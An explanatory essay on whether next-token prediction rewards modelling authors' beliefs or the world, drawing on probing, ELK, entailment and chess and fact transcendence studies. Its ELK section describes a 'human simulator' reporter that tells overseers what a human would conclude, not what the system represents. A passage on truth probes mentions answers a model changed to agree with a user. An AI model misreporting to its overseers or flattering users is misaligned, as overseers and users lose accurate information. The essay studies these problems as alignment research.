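# Does next-token prediction reward modeling what authors believe or modeling the world?

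## Two things a text predictor could model

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. People wrote most of the text it learns from, and they based it on their beliefs, some of which were false. One example is the claim that we only use ten percent of our brains. Scans show activity throughout the brain even during sleep, and damage to almost any region impairs some ability. Yet *We only use 10% of our brains*, an explainer on the myth, cites a survey in which 43 to 59 percent of teachers from around the world believed it. *Educational neuromyths in higher education* (Pesantez Aviles, Torres-Toukoumidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72.8 percent of 269 university teachers in Ecuador agreed that people use only a small part of the brain. Those teachers chose to take part, so the figure can't be generalized to other teachers.

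Suppose a program has to continue a page that begins "We only use". To give "ten percent" a high probability, it needs to have learned that people write this, and perhaps what sort of person does. Knowing how brains work doesn't seem to help. Now suppose the page is a neurologist's lecture notes and begins "Patients often tell me that we only use". The notes will soon explain why the patients are wrong, and knowing the facts about scans and injuries helps predict the words of that explanation. So training on text might reward a model for representing what authors believe, how things are, or both.

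### How prediction is scored

Language models process text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, a model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, given the text before them. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

A model is scored by its loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token. Lower is better. The loss is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For example, the loss is one bit for a token the model gave probability 1/2 and three bits for a token it gave probability 1/8.

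In an invented example, 100 authors finish the sentence "The share of the brain that people use, in percent, is". Of these, 80 write "10" and 20 write "100", and each number counts as one token.

- A model that gives 0.8 to "10" and 0.2 to "100" has an average loss of 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits.
- A model that gives 0.05 to "10" and 0.95 to "100" has an average loss of 0.8 × 4.32 + 0.2 × 0.07, or about 3.47 bits.

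The model that gives the correct number the higher probability has nearly five times the loss. No predictor that sees only this sentence can have an expected loss below 0.72 bits, because 0.8 and 0.2 are the true frequencies. An ideal predictor is one whose probabilities match the true distribution of the text, and no other predictor can have lower expected loss. If earlier pages reveal which of the hundred authors is writing, though, the loss can fall towards zero.

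Arithmetic coding, a standard way of compressing files, turns a model's predictions into a code whose length in bits almost exactly equals the model's total loss on the text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that training a language model amounts to training a compressor. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) states that the losses on successive tokens add up to the logarithm of one over the probability of the whole text. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) grades models by the size of the ideal code as a percentage of the document's original size. The loss has no separate term for truth, so a fact lowers it only where the fact helps to predict what somebody, or something, wrote.

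A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers usually train it further to act as an assistant, which is called post-training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats the base model as an estimate of how text is distributed in its training corpus, which "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". An ideal predictor of that corpus would produce errors about as often as the corpus's authors do.

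Kalai and colleagues mainly study another source of false output. Even a corpus with no errors leaves a model guessing about facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. A false sentence from a base model may therefore be a good imitation of a mistaken author or the result of a gap in what the model learned, and we can't tell which from the sentence alone.

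Some evidence suggests that base models don't simply copy the average person. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), they make many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people do, and they have trouble leaving out knowledge that the person they imitate would lack. This could reflect a grasp of the facts. It could also reflect the mix of authors, since the training text includes Wikipedia and books, whose writers probably know more than most people about their subjects.

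### Author belief and fact

A text predictor could model author belief, which is what the writer of a passage took to be true when writing, whether or not they say it. It could also model fact, which is how things are regardless of what any author believes. What the text states can differ from belief, from fact, or from both. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that predicting the next word sometimes leads a model to infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, at least approximately and in part.

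| Case | Example | Author belief | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief and fact agree | A teacher writes "Tokyo is in Japan" | Tokyo is in Japan | Tokyo is in Japan |
| The author is mistaken | A self-help book has "We only use ten percent of our brains" | People use a tenth of the brain | People use virtually all of it |
| The author is lying | The owner of a crashed car advertises it as "never in an accident" | The car crashed | The car crashed |
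| The claim is out of date | A 1999 newspaper has "The world has six billion people" | Six billion | Six billion then, over eight billion now |
| The author is pretending | A novelist writes "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" | Frodo never existed | Frodo never existed, though the sentence is true within the story |
| No author is involved | A weather station logs "06:00, −3.2 °C" | None | The air temperature, which the reading matches if the sensor works |

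When an author lies or pretends, what they believe usually matches the facts, and the text differs from both. A model that had worked out what the liar believes would then have the fact as well. When an author is mistaken, the belief is already wrong at the time of writing. An outdated claim was correct when written and is wrong only for later readers. The cases can also combine, as when a liar with wrong information writes something true by accident.

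*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) classifies statements by whether they are true today and whether a given historical character would have accepted them. Some are false but would have seemed true to Darwin, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". The paper matches these with false statements Darwin would have rejected, on the same topics. The matched statements are all false and differ only in whether Darwin would have believed them, as a clean test of the distinction between belief and fact requires.

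### Reading truth from a model's activations

A model's output is a poor guide to what it represents, since a good predictor will output falsehoods wherever an author would. Researchers therefore examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a sentence. They do this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property, such as truth, from the activations.

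In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models short statements, some true and some false ("The city of Chicago is in Canada"), and recorded the activations at the end of each one. Their simplest probe subtracts the average activation over the false statements from the average over the true ones. The difference is a "truth direction" in activation space, along which true and false statements separate. The probe classifies a new statement by how far its activations lie along this direction.

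In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") were over 95 percent accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. The direction also affects output. In one experiment, adding it to the activations for false statements moved the 13-billion-parameter model's verdict on them 85 percent of the way to its usual verdict on true ones.

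Marks and Tegmark have a good argument that the probe isn't just picking up likely wording. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Across such negated statements, truth and probability are negatively correlated. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked the wording separately. A classifier that saw only the words scored 0.50, or chance, on negated Spanish translations, where the published probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99.

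None of this separates fact from belief. Nearly everyone who writes about Tokyo is right about which country it is in, so on such statements a probe for "true" and a probe for "commonly believed" would give the same readings. Marks and Tegmark list this problem among their study's limitations. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) raises another possibility, that a probe picks up the likely beliefs of a person mentioned in the text.

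Newer results suggest that truth directions track something broader than fact. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including truth within fiction, and a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. A direction that groups correct statements about Frodo with correct statements about boiling water can't be tracking fact alone. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on answers that a model had changed to agree with a user, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well throughout.

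Sturgeon and colleagues come closest to separating belief from fact. After they fine-tuned a model to play historical characters, falsehoods that the character would have accepted moved only 0.05 of the distance from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. Belief still had a slight effect, because in character the model's activations marked down these falsehoods less than matched ones that the character would have rejected. The models had already been post-trained, so the result is only indirect evidence about what next-token prediction rewards.

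### What a person would say and what is so

The distinction makes little practical difference for the location of Tokyo, because anyone can look it up. It matters for people who want to learn what a model knows about questions they cannot check, such as whether a long, intricate program has a flaw. They need to know whether they are getting the facts or a prediction of what a person would say.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed to find truth in activations without any human labels, by searching for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. It worked better than one might expect. When the researchers put wrong answers into the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of the label-free probe went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The trouble is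 that human opinion is also fairly consistent. Someone who accepts the ten-percent claim will reject its negation, so a direction for "what most people think" could pass the same test. (Burns has separately argued that better prediction will push future models towards representing the facts.)

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that most methods they tried learned whichever feature was most salient in the data. On a set of political statements, the methods sorted well by political leaning but badly by factual correctness, even when prompted for correctness. They name human beliefs as one feature that may be more salient than truth. They didn't test that directly, but one experiment used something similar, a character in the prompt who agrees with one of the answers.

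The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. A thief might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the footage looks fine even though the diamond is gone. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the swap or the tampering somewhere. The owners therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", using situations simple enough that people are sure of the answer.

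Two very different reporters could come out of this training:

- A direct translator takes the predictor's internal picture of the situation and puts it into terms that people use. Its answers are what the human should believe.
- A human simulator takes the actions and the footage and works out what a person would conclude from them. Its answers are what the human would believe.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers to the training questions, so they have the same loss, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious reason why training would settle on one over the other. But if the people labeling the data make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies them. When the tampering is too clever for a person to spot, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

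The name "human simulator" can mislead. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that such a reporter need not be trying to please anyone. It works out an answer much as a person would, without drawing on the predictor, so it has a person's limits.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since formalized the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call the same idea an "evaluation simulator", since the grader need not be a person. One theorem shows that if the grader's mistakes follow a pattern the system can learn, every fully capable system becomes a simulator of the grader. Another covers graders who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In that case, a training method that doesn't favor any of the equally capable systems may still produce the simulator, but the theorem doesn't establish how often this would happen.

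In Christiano's vault example, the model predicts camera footage. The footage depends on the diamond, the thief and the wiring, so a model that ignored them would get it wrong. A language model predicts text. A guard who can't see the tampering will write in the logbook that the diamond is safe, and a language model can predict that entry without representing the tampering. Even a perfect direct translator could report only the facts that the model had come to represent by learning to predict text.

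## What an ideal predictor must infer about authors and the world

The diamond in the vault affects the guard's logbook in stages. The camera picks up light from the pedestal, the screen shows a picture, the guard forms a belief from the picture, and the belief shapes the entry. Most writing comes about in a similar way. An author forms beliefs from evidence about the world, then writes with those beliefs and some purpose in mind.

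*Language Models as Agent Models* describes the later stages as a sampling procedure. The procedure draws an author with certain beliefs and desires from a population. The author then forms an intention to communicate something and puts it into words, and a language model trains only on those words.

An Alignment Forum essay, *The cave allegory revisited*, compares a language model's position to that of the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only the shadows of real objects. The language model is one step further removed, because it has access only to what the prisoners say. Modeling the world outside the cave helps it predict their talk, but their habits of speech are in some ways easier to learn, because the speakers are closer to it than the world is. Much of the talk is also about fictional places such as Middle-earth, of which the prisoners have seen no shadows.

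### Why complete knowledge of the mind makes facts redundant

Write t for the next token, c for the text so far, w for a way the world might be, and m for a state the author's mind might be in. Ordinary probability theory then gives

P(t | c) = Σ P(w, m | c) × P(t | w, m, c)

where the sum runs over every combination of w and m. Each combination has a weight, which is its probability given the text so far. The prediction is the weighted average of what the author would write next under each combination. Training has already ruled out most worlds before a document begins. After enough atlases and travel guides, a predictor should give almost no weight to worlds in which Tokyo is in Canada.

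Suppose that the world affects the text only through the author's mind. Then, for any given m, changing w does not affect what the author writes, so P(t | w, m, c) equals P(t | m, c). This is why a model can predict the guard's mistaken entry without representing the theft. The same is true when the belief is correct. A teacher writes "Tokyo is in Japan" because the teacher believes it, and given that belief, the city's actual location adds nothing to the prediction.

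*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) builds a theory of next-token prediction on a similar sum, with hidden "concepts" in place of minds. It assumes that once the concepts are known, even the earlier text adds no information about the next token. For authors, that would hold only if m included a memory of the words already on the page, because the next word in a half-finished sentence depends on the words before it.

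The redundancy argument works only if m is a very complete description of the writer's mind as they write each token, because people look things up while writing. If someone stops partway through a letter to check a train time, the timetable would help to predict their new belief, even for a predictor that knew their mind perfectly when they started the letter. The world can also affect text without going through a writer's mind, as when a typewriter key is broken or a thermometer logs its readings automatically.

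### Why facts still lower the loss

No predictor sees m. It has to estimate the author's mind from the text so far, and this is where facts come back in:

P(m | c) = Σ P(w | c) × P(m | w, c)

People's beliefs depend on the facts, so knowing the facts helps a predictor estimate those beliefs. Knowing a fact reduces the average prediction loss, in bits, by the conditional mutual information between the fact and the next token, given the text so far. This reduction can't exceed the information the fact carries about the author's mind, and it is zero if the text has already fully revealed that mind.

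One fact can also help predict the beliefs of many authors. Knowing that there was a total solar eclipse over Stuttgart on 11 August 1999 helps to predict diaries from that day, school newsletters, advertisements for cardboard glasses and complaints about the traffic, even though the people who wrote them mostly never read one another. A predictor could learn separately what each of them believed about that day, but storing the fact that the eclipse happened takes less room and also helps to predict authors whose writing wasn't in the training text.

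Where nearly everyone is right, as with the location of Tokyo, a predictor could do just as well by learning what people say as by learning the facts. It could learn that people say there was an eclipse, for example, rather than that there was one. Modeling the world helps on questions that hardly anyone has written about. A predictor has no common opinion to learn there, but it may be able to work out the fact from other information and then expect that the author probably got it right too.

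### A yes/no question

On a hypothetical puzzle forum, people ask whether a number is prime, meaning divisible only by one and itself. Half the numbers they ask about are prime. The people who answer write "yes" or "no", always say what they believe, and are right 90 percent of the time. Somebody asks about 7,919, a number that nobody on the forum has mentioned before.

A predictor that can't tell whether 7,919 is prime has to give "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, for a loss of 1 bit. If authors answer "yes" 90% of the time, a predictor that can work out that the number is prime gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. Its average loss is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits, which is 0.53 bits lower.

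Now suppose the reply starts "I tried every possible divisor and none of them works, so my answer is". The author's belief is obvious, so either predictor can give "yes" a probability near 1, and knowing the correct answer doesn't improve the prediction. If the author had mistakenly announced a divisor, a good predictor would expect "no", even if it knew the number was prime.

Text often gives only a hint of what the author believes. Suppose that the reply's opening words suggest one answer, and that this matches the author's belief 80 percent of the time, whichever answer is correct. The fact is then worth something in between:

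| What the text so far reveals about the author's belief | Cost without the fact (bits) | Cost with the fact (bits) | Saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| A hint that is right 80 percent of the time | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| The belief itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This suggests that knowing the facts helps a predictor most early in a document, or whenever the author turns to a new subject, because the predictor then has little evidence of the author's relevant beliefs.

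The number 91 looks prime but equals 7 × 13. Suppose that 80 percent of authors answer "yes" when asked whether it is prime. A predictor that uses this frequency has an average loss of 0.72 bits and doesn't need to do any arithmetic. A predictor that works out the correct answer and assumes that authors are right 90 percent of the time, as usual, gives "yes" a probability of only 0.1. Its average loss is 0.8 × 3.32 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 2.69 bits. Ignoring the fact and giving both answers equal probability would have reduced the loss to 1 bit.

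The arithmetic was correct, but P(m | w, c), the model of how authors' beliefs depend on the facts, was wrong. A predictor that works out that 91 isn't prime, and has learned that 80 percent of authors get numbers like this wrong, also has an average loss of 0.72 bits on such questions. With these numbers, applying the simple rule that authors are right 90 percent of the time to every question still beats guessing as long as fewer than about 24 percent of the questions are like the one about 91.

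### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

In the forum example, the author's belief followed from the fact. Jacob Andreas describes the opposite extreme in *Language Models as Agent Models*, a set of texts whose content depends entirely on the author and not on the facts.

In Andreas's example, a committee writes an encyclopedia. A third of its members believe one set of propositions, A, and another third believe a different set, B. The rest, called O-type authors, believe everything in both sets, even where the sets contradict each other. Each article has a single author, who lists propositions at random from those they believe. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but every article by an A or B author is consistent with that author's beliefs.

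The best way to predict an article is to work out which kind of author is writing it. Assume that A and B are the same size and share no propositions. An A author is then twice as likely as an O author to write a given proposition from A. After one such proposition the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of an A author, and after five they are 32 to 1. A single proposition from B would then show that the author is an O author, because only O authors write from both.

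Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, on 10,000 of these articles, each ten propositions long and unlabeled by author. Of the articles the network then generated, 31 percent fitted an A author, 33 percent a B author, and 36 percent only an O author. A linear classifier could identify the type of author from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy. If each proposition is one token, that is about the best any method could do, because one O author in sixteen starts by chance with five propositions from the same set.

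The activations also controlled what the network wrote. When Andreas started it with the average activations from A articles, it produced A-type text 89 percent of the time. Andreas concludes that it makes no sense to ask what such a model as a whole believes about a proposition, and that beliefs belong only to the authors it models in a particular context.

Each article would be just as probable if A were true and B false as it would be the other way round, so training can't reward the network for learning which is true. Real authors differ from the committee because evidence shaped their beliefs. Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One neuron came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether the rating was high or low. Reviewers disagree much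 as the committee does, but a jacket with a bad zip will annoy a lot of them, so knowing the state of the zip helps to predict a review before any of it is written.

### Hidden causes inside trained networks

An ideal predictor only has to produce the right probabilities. A table listing the next-token probabilities for every possible context would do that without representing authors or the world, though no computer could store it. We need experiments to find out whether trained networks compute anything like the sum over hidden causes.

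Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested this with hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols. To predict them as well as possible, the observer has to keep a running estimate of how likely each hidden state is. This estimate is usually called the belief state, but the belief is the observer's, not an author's.

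The researchers gave six open language models long strings of letters from 40 such processes. Linear probes could read the belief state from the models' activations, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). Replacing the relevant part of the activations with an unrelated belief state made the predictions much worse. The models' outputs were not ideal, even though the researchers had picked processes that the models predicted well. On four representative processes, the main model did about as well as a method that looks only at the last 4 to 11 letters.

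Authors and facts are two hidden causes of text, and a network might track them separately or together. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on tokens that combined the outputs of five hidden, independent processes. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions of activation space, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The networks ended up using about 10, although they had the capacity for more.

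A predictor can track hidden causes separately without losing anything as long as they are independent given the text, but facts and authors often aren't. Suppose a stranger online gives a surprising answer to a question, and is either an expert who is always right or a prankster who is always wrong. Either the answer is true and the stranger is an expert, or it is false and the stranger is a prankster. A predictor with one estimate for the fact and another for the stranger can't record that the two are linked. If a second source then confirms the answer, the predictor should expect the stranger's next answer to be true, which it can do only if it has recorded that link.

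When Shai and colleagues trained networks on processes with connections of this kind, the networks first learned to represent the parts separately, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate. They added the extra dimensions only gradually. The experiment did not test facts or authors, but if language models behave similarly, they may learn who is writing and what is true separately, well before they learn how the two are related.

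Several authors can also share a document, as in a forum thread. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on sequences that two simple agents produced by responding to each other. The activations held a separate estimate of each agent's hidden state, which linear probes could read almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). Replacing the estimate for one agent with a different state shifted the predictions about 98 percent of the way to the correct ones for that state, though this didn't work for every process they tried.

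Their proof that the two estimates can stay separate assumes that the agents' states start out uncorrelated. But the beliefs of people who live in the same world are already correlated, because the same facts have shaped them. This gives a predictor another use for facts. If it knows the relevant fact about the eclipse, it can treat two strangers' beliefs about it as roughly independent, instead of having to keep adjusting its estimate of one stranger's beliefs based on what the other writes.

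Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents in a feedback loop, whatever produced it. A good fit to such a description is therefore weak evidence that two agents exist. Similarly, the sum over worlds and minds is a correct way to write the prediction, but a network could reach the same probabilities by dividing the hidden causes differently, into parts that match neither "author" nor "fact".

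### What the words of sincere authors reveal

If text comes from minds, its statistics should show how beliefs relate to each other. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) prove a version of this for entailment in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first.

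In this model, each author has a belief state, a full description of the world as the author believes it to be. The probability of a text is its average probability over all the belief states authors might have. The simplest authors pick at random from the sentences they believe, and may also stop writing.

Suppose a third of authors believe John has no cats, a third believe he has one, and a third believe he has two. Each author can write "at least one", write "at least two", or stop.

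- Authors who believe in two cats have three options, so each has a probability of 1/3. "At least two" followed by "at least one" has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27. "At least two" written twice also has a probability of 1/27. The two are equal, so "at least two" entails "at least one".
- "At least one" followed by "at least two" again has a probability of 1/27, or about 0.04, since only the two-cat authors would write it. The one-cat authors can write "at least one" twice, though, which brings the probability of that text up to 0.12. The two are unequal, so "at least one" doesn't entail "at least two".

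The general proof works the same way for any two sentences x and y. Authors who believe x but not y sometimes write x twice but never write x and then y. If there are any such authors, x followed by x is more probable than x followed by y. The two probabilities are equal only if nobody could believe x without believing y, which is what entailment means here. The proof works only if every possible belief state occurs in some author, however rarely.

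Real people don't pick true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore also consider authors who try to be informative and brief, following the philosopher Paul Grice. These authors are more likely to write a sentence the more it tells the reader, and less likely the more it costs to produce, for instance because it is long. If x entails y, then after x, neither writing y nor stopping tells the reader anything new. Only their costs matter. The same is true after y itself. So whenever x entails y,

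P(x then y) / P(x then stop) = P(y then y) / P(y then stop)

The original paper says that the equation holds only for entailment. An erratum corrects this, because the equation can also hold for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other.

Merrill and colleagues point out that their simplest authors only have to write what they believe, so the theory allows false statements in the training text, including false statements about John's cats. The formula has no term for the actual world. An ideal predictor learns from such text which beliefs go together. This helps it infer one fact from another, but doesn't let it distinguish a consistent set of true beliefs from a consistent set of false ones.

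A further theorem drops the assumptions about how authors choose their words. It shows that an ideal model's probabilities contain the entailments as long as meaning makes some difference to the probability of some text. However, the theorem doesn't provide a method for extracting them or establish whether any computer program could.

A model trained on a finite amount of text is also far from an ideal predictor. By the paper's estimate, checking the equation for four-word sentences by counting how often texts occur would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the training data of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. Checking it for ten-word sentences would take ten million times as much text. A trained model can estimate the probability of texts it has never seen, but the equation depends on how likely people are to write the same sentence twice in a row. People rarely do that, so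 a model can get the probability badly wrong with almost no effect on its loss.

### How the entailment test fared on real models

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried the test on models trained on ordinary text, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. It computed a score for sentence pairs from standard entailment benchmarks, using the logarithms of the four probabilities in the equation. According to the theory, a score near zero indicates entailment and a higher score indicates no entailment.

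The scores separated the two kinds of pairs better than chance on all the broad benchmarks, but pairs with entailment had the higher scores, the opposite of what the theory predicted. On these benchmarks, the reversed test also worked better for models that were better at predicting text, and it improved steadily during one model's training. Getting better at next-token prediction therefore seems to involve getting better at something related to entailment. The theory's original direction was correct for sentences whose logic depends on "and" and "or", and mostly correct for sentences about numbers.

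The problem is probably the assumption that authors avoid saying what their readers can already infer. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, Wikipedia, reviews and other text for sentences that followed from the five sentences before them, and found that between 0.24 and 1.88 percent did, depending on the source. They estimate that the rate would be at most about 0.001 percent if authors always avoided redundancy. Of the examples they examined, 44 percent were repetitions, such as an angry reviewer insisting a second time that the fruit in the beer was a lemon, and another 36 percent were summaries or conclusions.

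Repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the reversal. If authors repeat themselves in case the reader missed something, a modified test should cancel the effect, but its results were reversed too. Merrill and colleagues find another explanation more promising: people like to state a conclusion after giving the reasons for it, which makes a sentence more likely when the previous ones entail it. They haven't worked out why "and" and "or" would be exceptions. The models' estimates of these probabilities may also be systematically wrong, in which case the reversal would be evidence about the models and not about how people write.

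## Errors that authors share and errors they make separately

Suppose 100 people multiply 17 by 24 in their heads. Forty write the correct answer, 408. The other sixty make different mistakes, and each writes a different wrong number. The same people then write down what cracking your knuckles does to the joints. Forty write "nothing" and sixty write "arthritis", a popular misconception.

Forty percent of the answers to each question are correct. The wrong products are scattered errors that differ from author to author, so 408 is still by far the most common answer to the multiplication. The arthritis claim is a shared error that many authors make in the same form, so the most common answer about knuckles is false.

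If each answer counts as one token, an ideal predictor gives 408 a probability of 0.4 and each wrong number 0.01, for an average loss of about 4.5 bits. A predictor that gives 408 a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest evenly among the wrong numbers has an average loss of about 5.6 bits. So even when errors are scattered, training doesn't reward a model for being right more often than the authors are.

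Training rewards learning to multiply, just as it rewards recognizing primes on the puzzle forum, because a predictor that can multiply can assign the 0.4 probability to the correct product. But it has no information about which slip a given person will make, and the answers have only the correct product in common. When authors share an error, however, a predictor can learn the misconception as easily as the fact.

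How often a model writes the correct answer also depends on the sampling temperature. At temperature 1, the software picks each token with the probability the model gave it. Lower temperatures favor the more probable tokens. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Greedy decoding, which corresponds to temperature 0, always picks the most probable token.

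| How the software picks the answer | Chance of a correct product | Chance of a correct answer about knuckles |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 96% | 31% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

Sampling at a low temperature works like a vote among the authors, because it favors the most common answer. It suppresses errors that authors make separately, but it reinforces a shared error if more people make it than avoid it. The training loss uses the model's original probabilities, so it corresponds to temperature 1.

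### Chess models that outplay their teachers

In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this idea on chess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on games from Lichess, a free chess site. The models learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game, and never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

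At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost greedy, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They were stronger than the players in their training data only at low temperatures. A weak player may make reasonable moves for most of a game and then blunder, and if different players blunder in different ways, a vote among them avoids most of the blunders. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points in the average position, but by more than 5 in some. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's top-ranked move from 22.6 to 29.6 percent.

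Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor at temperature 1 can't have a higher expected score than the best player it learned from, if every player is equally likely to be the one moving in any given position. The predictor with the lowest loss then gives each move the average of the players' probabilities for it. Its expected score is therefore the average of the players' expected scores, which can't be higher than the best player's.

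The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them even at low temperatures. These players chose less varied moves in the same position. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays roughly like one rated 1500 with random mistakes added, but that a player rated 1500 isn't a noisy version of one rated 2000. If so, players rated 1500 mostly overlook the same things, which a vote can't correct. The researchers also caution that a model's success at removing noise isn't evidence that it can find solutions beyond any human expert.

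### A hundred simulated experts

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, ran a similar test with facts. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places so that GPT-2 couldn't already have learned them. Each simulated expert knew a fixed share of the facts and believed a false version of the rest, such as the wrong country for a person. The experts then wrote paragraphs stating what they believed, and the researchers trained GPT-2 on those paragraphs.

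With 100 experts who each knew 20 percent of the facts, the model got more than 80 percent right under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed near the experts' 20 percent.

Training rewards the accuracy near 20 percent. A model that was right 80 percent of the time at temperature 1 would have a higher loss on these experts' writing, because it would give too little probability to their mistakes. The truth is usually the most common answer to each question, so the model's probabilities contain the information needed to pick it out. But the 80 percent accuracy came from how the researchers chose to draw answers after training.

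A majority vote among authors gives the wrong answer when most of them share a misconception. But a next-token predictor learns from how often statements appear, so prolific authors count for more, and people who know a subject may write more about it than people who don't. If 10 percent of authors know that cracking your knuckles is harmless, and each writes twelve times as much about it as a mistaken author does, then 57 percent of the statements on the subject are true.

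In another experiment, Abreu and colleagues gave each expert knowledge of only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, concentrated in certain topics, and varied how closely the experts kept to topics they knew. With enough experts who mostly kept to their own topics, the model's accuracy under greedy decoding was nearly perfect. The researchers present this as a remedy for shared misconceptions, but their procedure seems to generate each expert's false beliefs separately, so the experiment is a better test of specialization than of shared error.

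Specialization also violates the chess proof's assumption that all authors are equally likely to comment on everything. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 10 percent of the time in the other's. Across both fields, each is right half the time. But if each writes only about their own field, 90 percent of what they write is true, and an ideal predictor of their writing is right 90 percent of the time at temperature 1. In this case, training rewards a model for being right more often across both fields than either author.

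### A true answer and a false one, equally often

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers from scratch on mathematical text to test whether training favors true answers when false ones appear equally often. The main training text contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contain random errors in one version of the text, while in another they all follow one false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

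When errors are random, it is misleading to test a model by checking whether it gives the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one. Suppose a model has learned only that half the solutions are wrong, and there are ten ways to go wrong on a certain problem. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05. The correct solution is then more probable than any single wrong one, even though the wrong solutions together are just as probable.

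Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for each problem, 12 on average, and calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all the wrong solutions on the list)

A model that matches the frequencies in the training text has a share of exactly 50 percent, however many different errors are possible.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: how often the correct solution beats one wrong one | Random errors: share | One false rule: share | One false rule: share, solutions of equal length |
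|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution gets 59.0 percent of the probability when the false solutions contain random errors. With a separately built training text, it gets 59.4 percent. When the false solutions follow one false rule, the correct solution gets about half at most. Some shares are slightly below half, mainly because the false solutions are a little shorter on average and shorter strings tend to get more probability.

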